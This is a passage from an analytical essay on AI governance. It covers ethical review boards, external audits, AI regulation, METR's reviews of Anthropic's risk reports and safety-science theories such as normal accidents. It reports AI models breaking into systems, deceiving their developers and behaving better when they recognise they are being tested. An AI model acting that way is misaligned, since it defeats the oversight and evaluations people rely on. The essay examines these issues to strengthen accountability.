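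The survey measured researchers' opinions of the process while they depended on it for funding, and it did not measure harm. Still, a researcher's report of having changed a design is better evidence than a signed form.

Microsoft's review of "sensitive uses" began in 2019 and covers sales as well as products. Employees have to report any planned use that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A team of specialists can then attach conditions or advise against going ahead. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell face recognition to a California police force that wanted to scan everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft expected the software to misidentify women and minorities more often, which would lead officers to hold more of them for questioning. According to Microsoft's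 transparency report, the team had received more than 900 cases by the end of 2023, including 300 that year. Employees are using the process, but these totals don't measure how often it changes anything.

A supplier's reviewers also have trouble seeing how customers later use its products. In May 2025 Microsoft said that a review had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry was breaking its terms of service. In August the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated again and in September cut off some of the unit's services. The company said that out of respect for privacy it had not looked at the customer's content, so it had depended on journalists to learn what was stored there.

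| | Internal audit | Stanford's review | Microsoft's sensitive uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A product in development | A grant application | A use in one of three risk categories |
| Reviewers | Employees outside the product team | Professors from several fields | Company specialists |
| Power to block | Whatever managers allow | No grant until the review is finished | Refusal or conditions, with the company's backing |
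| Evidence of effect | An imaginary example | One year's survey and interviews | Case totals and a few known refusals |

Stanford's ethical review has the clearest power to block projects and the best evidence behind it, but it also has the easiest job, because a professor loses little by waiting a month for a grant, while a company that delays a product may lose customers to a rival.

### What reviews change

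Nobody seems to have compared failure rates in similar organisations with and without ethical review. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures* asked 20 specialists whether well-developed programmes for responsible AI minimise failures, and 17 agreed. But several of them run such programmes, and none of their answers is outcome data. Richard Benjamins of the telecoms company Telefónica, who agreed, warned that detecting a possible failure does not prevent it unless the organisation acts, and that it may not act if the failure is good for business. The Dutch government, which profited from wrongful reclaims, is an extreme case.

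*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) uses interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies to explain why acting on ethical concerns is difficult. The interviewees' colleagues cared most about launching products, and managers rewarded measurable results, which ethics staff rarely had. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Raising objections was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. The interviews cannot show how common these conditions are, but such conditions would weaken any review that depends on persuasion.

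Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilots of their training framework in 2026, with about 430 participants, including members of research ethics committees, engineers, students and policymakers. Reviewers tended to treat everything as urgent and ask for dozens of measures, so the trainers limited them to eight. Engineers often focused on a single technical problem and missed the rest.

Participants also found different problems in the same case. Lawyers began with privacy and discrimination, many engineers with robustness, and policymakers often with discrimination and well-being. The result of an ethical review, like that of a hazard analysis, therefore depends partly on who does the review. If two panels review the same case and share only two concerns out of ten, one panel's approval is weak evidence that the case is ethically sound.

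Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what participants learned, and the feedback was informal. They want later studies to test whether trained people handle ethical problems better in real projects. The pilots help identify where reviewers go wrong, but they are still weak evidence that training corrects those mistakes.

### Ethics washing and reviewers without power

Critics use the term "ethics washing" when an organisation advertises ethical commitments to protect its reputation or avoid regulation but changes little else. An early target was the expert group behind the EU's assessment list. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that industry dominated it and that the group had removed "red lines", such as a ban on scoring citizens' behaviour, from its guidelines. The EU later banned some forms of social scoring by law.

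A fair test for ethics washing is to ask what the organisation has given up because of a review. Microsoft turned down a sale to the Californian police, which is hard to explain as publicity alone. A company that reports 300 reviews and no changed decisions deserves more suspicion. But Elettra Bietti (2020) warned against dismissing all ethical work in companies as a sham, since critics need moral arguments too.

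Even sincere reviewers may lack power. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took its ethics board's advice in 2019 and kept face recognition off its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations had more effect than the vote, but members who resign give up their say in later decisions. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition.

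Giving reviewers a veto would help, but teams that fear a refusal may describe a project vaguely or avoid submitting it, and reviewers who answer for every harm may block useful products. A company could instead let one named executive overrule the reviewers, with written reasons, and send every such decision to the board of directors. A rule like this might have forced a manager at the benefits office to sign a rejection of Palmen's memo.

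### Vague principles and absent people

Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argued that principles such as fairness are too abstract to guide developers, and that agreement on these principles hides disagreement about what they require. An experiment by McNamara and colleagues (2018) supports part of this argument. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to make a series of ethical decisions about software. Participants who were told to consider a professional code of ethics decided no differently from the rest.

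Prégent and Grinbaum saw similar vagueness when participants moved the same worry from privacy to well-being, or from discrimination to oversight. This vagueness matters less if everyone ends up with the same condition. The retailer's engineers don't need to know which principle a rule belongs to in order to test whether a person answers complaints within five days.

However, a precise condition can be too narrow. Dobbe describes how designers can adjust a crime-prediction model until it meets a measure of fairness, while police still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. Those arrests may then become training data for the next model. A test of the model alone would not detect this, so the condition should also cover how people use the model's output.

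Another criticism is that reviewers rarely include the people a system affects. All three designs above rely on employees or professors. In the Dutch case, parents had the information that officials lacked, but the office explained its decisions badly, handled objections slowly and did not have them assessed independently of the first decision-maker. Officials could have noticed the problem from the parents' complaints if anyone had counted them. The 2024 inquiry therefore recommended a right to personal contact with the government and easier access to legal help.

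The retailer could choose ten customers whose requests it refused and pay them to review the agent's instructions and messages. They would probably spot confusing wording that staff no longer notice. Ten people cannot represent everyone, and the customers who gave up without complaining are the hardest to find, so the retailer should also call a few people who never replied to a refusal.

### Political choices

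A deeper objection is that talk of reliability turns political choices into technical ones. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) studied public statements on AI ethics and found that they mostly discussed how to design systems well, and seldom whether to build them. Prégent and Grinbaum's exercises have a similar emphasis. Participants may conclude that a system should not go ahead, but their main task is to find workable changes, and trainers help them set aside broader concerns about AI.

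The objection is right that no error rate can justify the goal. A benefits office that wrongly accused only 1% of parents could still ruin people over a missing signature. But numbers can also reveal a political choice that officials have hidden. If the tax administration had needed a signed reliability case for its group checks, someone would have had to write that it was acceptable to harm one honest parent in five, and a minister would have had to agree or refuse.

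Giving such choices to elected politicians does not guarantee a fair result. The 2024 inquiry found that members of parliament had themselves pushed for tough action on fraud. A review can still make sure politicians know what they are choosing.

The Dutch government again had to choose between errors when it compensated the parents. Its records of letters to parents seemed incomplete, so it decided to believe those who said they had never received one. The finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), states that the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025, each entitled to at least €30,000. NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026) reports that some 20,000 parents may have received money they were not entitled to. If so, the errors cost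 at least €600 million. But a stricter policy would have denied compensation to real victims. About 14,740 of the recognised parents had failed the ministry's first, quicker check, and qualified only after officials examined their files more closely and listened to their accounts.

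## Outside audit and legal duties

In 2017, Sandra Palmen's memo set out the benefits office's mistakes, but her managers were free to ignore it. The data protection authority was harder to ignore because it could demand the office's files, employed people who understood them, did not answer to the tax administration, and could fine the minister. An outside check needs access, competence, independence and the power to impose consequences.

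An outside audit can help even before the auditor has read anything. Anthropic's July search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts, which its staff came across in August while assembling material to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might not have found the January incident if it had not been preparing transcripts for METR.

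### What an outside check needs

Suppose the retailer hires an auditor for its refund agent. If the auditor draws 300 decisions at random from the full log and finds no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A clean result is weak evidence if the refund team picks the 300, so the auditor's access has to include the right to choose which decisions to read.

An accountant could compare those decisions with the returns policy, but might not know that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists this kind of expertise among the things evaluators need. It also lists independence, so evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The retailer should add that nobody may audit their own work, which rules out the consultant who wrote the agent's tests last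 year.

Somebody then has to act on the result. If the auditor finds that 2% of decisions are wrong but only the refund manager reads the report, the agent may keep running unchanged. The board could agree in advance to cut the agent's payment limit if the error rate is above 1%, or to publish the rate whatever it is.

### What the main frameworks require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* means setting rules and assigning responsibility, as the retailer does when it names an owner for the returns rules. *Map* means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and how it could do harm, which the retailer does in its hazard analysis. *Measure* means testing and monitoring the system, as with the retailer's weekly sample. *Manage* means deciding which risks to act on and then doing so,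 as when the retailer cuts the payment limit after six errors. NIST sets no pass mark, so a company can cite the framework without following it closely.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is more demanding because a company can fail it. The company must run a management system for AI, with assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits, reviews by senior managers and a process for correcting failures. It must also work through a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out. A certification body inspects all this and normally comes back every year. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how well any particular agent works, so the retailer could keep its certificate after refusing hundreds of valid refunds, provided it recorded the problem and dealt with it properly.

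The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The provider must have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data and changes, and a clear division of responsibility among its staff. After the sale, it must collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance for as long as the system is in use.

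Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the system seems dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so discrimination by a benefits system could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

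Most of this is not yet in force. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Once the high-risk duties apply, most providers will assess their own compliance. An outside body will be required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one.

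California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, and they may not punish whistleblowers. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins of summer 2026 hurt nobody, so they would have to qualify under a narrower category that covers models deceiving their developers. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits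 from a draft of the law.

| Framework | Who has to follow it | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Nobody | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that want the certificate | Certification body | Loss of the certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Mostly self-assessment, plus government inspectors | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
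| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue, which could easily be less than the cost of delaying a model by a week. The EU's penalties are large enough to make a delay the less expensive option.

These laws barely regulate the refund agent. The EU's act doesn't cover a shop that handles only British orders, and refunds are not on its high-risk list. If the retailer expanded to France, its main duty under the act would be to tell customers they were dealing with a machine. Ordinary consumer law still applies, but nobody would inspect the agent before it started refusing refunds.

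### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the US government. The accord contained four commitments and no dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). In early December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a timetable. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

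The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording describes the summer's break-ins well and, unusually for a pledge, is specific enough to test.

The commitment on auditors is much vaguer. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The published commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see, who is qualified to be one, whether anyone outside the company will read the findings, or what happens if the findings are bad.

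An earlier set of pledges had the same weakness. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies committed to let both outsiders and their own staff attack their models to look for dangers. O'Brien and Miller, reporting at the time, noted that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The accord lets each company choose who audits its technology.

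Government testing avoids the problem of who pays the auditor. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The department can also impose consequences. In June it cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release. But it acted under export-control rules, and a company can't prepare for such an order as it can for an audit with known criteria.

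### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work shows how much the terms of a review affect what readers can learn from it. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. METR has checked parts of these arguments since 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage.

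In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. That evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, and METR objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which Anthropic's own reviewers had missed. The error was small, but one answer matters in a survey of that size.

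The October review dealt with misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

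A conclusion that rests on limited capability does not last long. The refund agent can't steal £10,000 in one payment because its limit is £200, but the retailer can't infer from that what would happen if it raised the limit. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had already raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", and that it disclosed a gap in one of its misuse filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

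In November METR published the results of a review with far more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

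METR (2026) had also made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, on different terms again:

| Review in 2026 | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Mainly scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, plus ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
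| November, automated research | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

Readers could see everything METR wrote in October, but METR had seen little. By November it had seen a lot but could show little of it, so readers had to trust its judgement. Neither arrangement is obviously better, but for a question such as whether a threshold has been crossed, I would put more weight on the November kind, provided the reviewer is free to publish its conclusion and disclose what is missing.

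Access also varies less between companies than one might expect. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR (2026) concluded that, for misalignment, assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. This makes sense because a company may use a model internally for months before any customer does. Outside testers have found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

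### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies whether or not they cooperate, unlike reviews such as METR's, which cover only companies that agree to them. For the summer edition, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their scores.

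Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, no company scored above a D+.

The panel's comments are more useful than the grades. The panel thought the companies' safety frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the safety advisory group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of senior executives, a problem Uber's test division also had.

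The index measures practices rather than failures, and there is no evidence yet that a company graded C has fewer accidents than one graded D. It also rewards disclosure, so a company with good private procedures would score badly. The institute could fairly reply that outsiders have no reason to believe in procedures they cannot see. Two indicators are harder to defend, as one gives credit for answering the institute's own survey and the other for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

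Mistral, the only European company in the index, came last even though the EU has the most extensive AI law. This isn't strong evidence that the law fails, because the data for the index were collected two months before the Commission could enforce the law's rules on general-purpose models.

### Who pays the auditor

A long-standing criticism of auditing is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to plants at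 random, and other engineers rechecked some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Still, the six companies that signed the accord, which now each hire their own auditors, could copy the whole arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting a government office assign the auditors.

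METR relies on donations and does not take cash from AI companies for its assessments. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts that remain. Gyges (2026) nevertheless concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. It shares a building with some of their staff and acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

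The best reply is that METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both May and October, which reviewers protecting the company would hardly have done. But this doesn't answer Gyges' other two objections, which concern numbers and power. METR has about 35 employees. In Anthropic's large scan, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If each employee read 100 a day, METR would need about seven years to read them all. Anthropic used Claude to read them instead, and an outside team would probably have to use an AI system too, perhaps one made by the company under review.

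METR's power is limited because it works at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges treats this as the least of the objections, but it may be the most serious. Even if a reviewer with friends at the company remains honest, the company can stop inviting reviewers whose findings it dislikes. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. More reviewers would help with the workload, but the company could then favour the most lenient. A law could prevent this by giving an approved auditor a fixed term that only the regulator can end.

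### Paperwork and one-sided arguments

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument that it was safe to fly. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the work as a paper exercise. They left more than 40% of the hazards open. An independent adviser supported the case without examining it properly. A careful analysis would have revealed the fire risk.

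The Nimrod had both a safety case and an outside check, and neither worked. Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage such failures, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight main claims about misalignment and a list of limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This possibility affects several of the claims at once. If a model behaves well because it knows it is being watched, tests of both its abilities and its intentions become weaker evidence, so the eight claims no longer give eight separate reasons for confidence. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can help find mistakes but is not independent.

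Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to change what their authors look for. Bloomfield and Rushby's demand that authors record their doubts has a similar purpose. The retailer could go further and give an engineer from another team two days to write the best argument against launching the refund agent. If an honest attempt produces only a weak argument, that is better evidence for launching than another page from the refund team.

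SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own published frameworks, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint of this kind from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin considered Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than the company's main safety policy and pointed out that the framework has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. That is a fair point about a technology that changes every few months, but a rule that the company can relax whenever it becomes inconvenient gives outsiders little protection. The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

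Publishing a framework still has some value. Before SB 53, a company could change its safety policy quietly or have none. Now a large developer that changes its framework has to publish the new version and explain the change, and critics like Calvin can compare it with the old one.

### Safety washing

Some critics think that much of this activity is safety washing, the counterpart of ethics washing. It can happen without dishonesty. Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company can therefore report progress on safety each year simply because its models are becoming more capable, even if they are no less likely to misuse their new abilities.

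An outside audit can also serve as publicity, because "independently reviewed" sounds reassuring whatever the reviewer found. Anthropic can reply that it allowed METR to publish severe criticism, which would be a strange choice if it only wanted good publicity. But a company risks little by accepting criticism if its models stay in use regardless. An audit would mean more if the company announced beforehand which findings would make it withdraw a model or delay the next one.

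## Whether organisations can prevent serious accidents

A company that says in advance which audit findings would make it withdraw a model is preparing only for dangers that someone has foreseen. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents that nobody foresaw, however well people manage them. A group of researchers in California replied that certain organisations had run such technologies for decades with very few accidents, and tried to find out how.

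### Perrow's argument

Perrow developed his argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the instruments gave the operators a confusing and partly contradictory picture. They had trained for the faults they expected but not for this combination, as Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The argument has four steps:

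1. Some systems are interactively complex, which means that their parts affect one another in ways that designers can't fully foresee.
2. Some of these systems are also tightly coupled. One event leads quickly to the next, and operators have little time or slack in which to step in.
3. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in an unexpected way and spread before anyone understands them.
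4. Backups and other safety devices cannot prevent this, because they add parts and so create more interactions.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system, but normal accidents in this sense can be common or rare. Suppose there are 100 plants, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of at least one accident reaches 50% after about seven years. If better management cuts each plant's risk to 1 in 100,000, it takes about 700 years. Accidents are inevitable in both cases, so Perrow could be right about that and still have underrated what managers can do.

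In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, but they object to how Perrow sorted whole industries by these properties. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, although both have good safety records. Manufacturing went in the least dangerous group, even though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some industries' coupling partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

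The fourth step is the weakest. Backups add complexity, but engineers can also replace a dangerous material or separate parts that don't need to interact, and these changes can make a system simpler. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled.

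*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI system requires describing that system's actual interactions. The refund agent is fairly complex because its decisions depend on a model, a policy, a payment service and several teams. It is tightly coupled only if it pays refunds immediately. If the retailer holds all payments until the next morning, staff have the night to find duplicates, and the delay does customers little harm. An agent that repairs software during a cyberattack can't wait until morning, so Perrow's argument applies more strongly to it.

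### Five practices

The California researchers, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and nuclear plants. They were interested in groups that could not learn by trial and error because, in the words of a recollection quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*, "the first error was the last trial". In 1999 Karl Weick and two colleagues condensed the findings into five practices of high-reliability organisations:

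| Practice | What people do | Example with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough | After a month with no reported errors, the team checks that reviewers are still reading the cases |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different training and challenge the favoured explanation | An engineer who blames the model for a wave of refusals also has to test the policy text and the payment software |
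| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows what the system is doing and asks whether the known inputs explain it | Someone on each shift watches live decisions next to a list of the day's changes |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising when something unexpected happens | The team switches the agent off one morning without notice, and staff handle refunds by hand |
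| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank, and let anyone stop the work | A support worker can pause the agent without asking a manager |

The last practice needs a limit. Leveson and colleagues point out that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, but low-ranking staff can change the plan only in that direction. The retailer could similarly let any support worker lower the agent's payment limit but not raise it. Stopping can also be dangerous. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records could likewise do more damage than letting it finish, so engineers have to design a safe way to stop it before they give everyone the right to do so.

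Dietterich suggested building the practices into the technology as well, with AI systems that watch for near misses, combine different models so that one model's mistakes do less damage, and halt operations when the human team becomes complacent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports a design of this kind and matches each practice to a software feature. For example, it equates deference to expertise with a vote among several AI agents. But deference to expertise means that one well-informed person can overrule a majority, which a vote prevents.

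### Organisations chosen for their success

The researchers picked organisations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common, which is a poor way to find causes. Suppose 100 plants follow the same practices and each has a 2% chance of a serious accident every year. About 67 will have no accident in 20 years, and anyone who studied only those 67 might credit their success to practices that the other 33 shared.

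Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations chosen for study had unusual advantages. Their staff knew almost everything about the technology, which changed slowly. Safety was often the purpose of the work or easy to put first. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, whereas in wartime the captain might have to launch aircraft despite the weather.

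Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to interpret. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses from the American arsenal. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

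A follower of Perrow would say that the alarm, a safety device, had created the danger, while a high-reliability researcher would say that somebody on the spot had noticed the mistake and stopped it. Leveson and colleagues see the same ambiguity in Sagan's whole collection. The long-term record is also inconclusive. When Leveson and colleagues wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, but by the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental detonation rule out only an annual risk above about 5%.

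Their main objection is that both schools confuse reliability with safety, the mistake that Leveson illustrated with the chemical reactor. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the movement produced a signal that the software treated as touchdown. The software shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Every part had worked as specified, so spare copies of the parts would not have prevented the crash.

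The objection is strong against the high-reliability school's faith in backups but weaker against the five practices as a whole, because people who distrust simple explanations and watch the entire operation are looking for this kind of interaction. They still need enough technical knowledge to recognise it.

### Hospitals that adopted the practices

Hospitals provide a better test, because many adopted the practices deliberately and measured the results. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, argued that hospitals should do this at a time when, in their view, none had achieved consistent excellence throughout. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched for studies of the outcomes and found that only 11 of 3,305 search results qualified.

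The most encouraging of these studies followed 32 American children's hospitals from 2012 to 2015. Serious safety events fell by about a third, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. Eight of nine common hospital-acquired conditions, such as infections and pressure ulcers, also became less frequent. But the study compared the hospitals only with their own earlier records, so other improvements in medicine over those years could explain part of the fall.

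A study of American veterans' facilities did have a comparison group. At the 18 facilities that adopted the practices first, staff attitudes to safety mostly improved more than at the 121 others, and staff reported more events. Events that caused less serious harm became slightly more common at the 18 and less common at the others, which Morales and colleagues think is probably due to better reporting. The frequency of events that caused death or permanent injury did not differ significantly between the two groups.

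Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed children's hospitals about how fully they had adopted high-reliability practices. Hospitals' overall scores had no significant link with harm to patients. Higher scores for safety culture were associated with less harm, but the results covered only 25 of the 95 hospitals invited, and safer hospitals may find it easier to have a good culture.

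Morales and colleagues conclude that the practices have a positive effect, which is somewhat generous. In their discussion, they credit one veterans' hospital with reducing serious events, but their table shows that only potential serious events fell there, from 103.9 to 41.9 per 10,000 patients. Actual serious events did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues also did not assess the quality of the studies.

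Part of the difficulty is that serious events are rare. At the children's hospitals' starting rate, a hospital with 100,000 patient days a year would expect about eight. Even if nothing improved, chance alone would give it five or fewer in more than one year out of five, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. Hospitals also differ in how they count these events, and *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children's Hospitals* notes that there is no agreed and validated measure of overall patient safety.

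The practices therefore seem to help with familiar harms such as infections and falls, which happen often enough for staff to learn what prevents them. There is little evidence on whether they prevent disasters that an organisation has never had, which is what Perrow and his critics disagreed about.

### Normalisation of deviance

Organisations can also lose good habits without noticing, as staff get used to a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book studies the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

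Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights. Engineers recorded the erosion openly, but every safe return made it look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in freezing weather, and managers overruled them. By then, as Barkett and colleagues describe it, the burden of proof had reversed. NASA required those who urged caution to prove that a launch was unsafe, instead of requiring evidence that it was safe.

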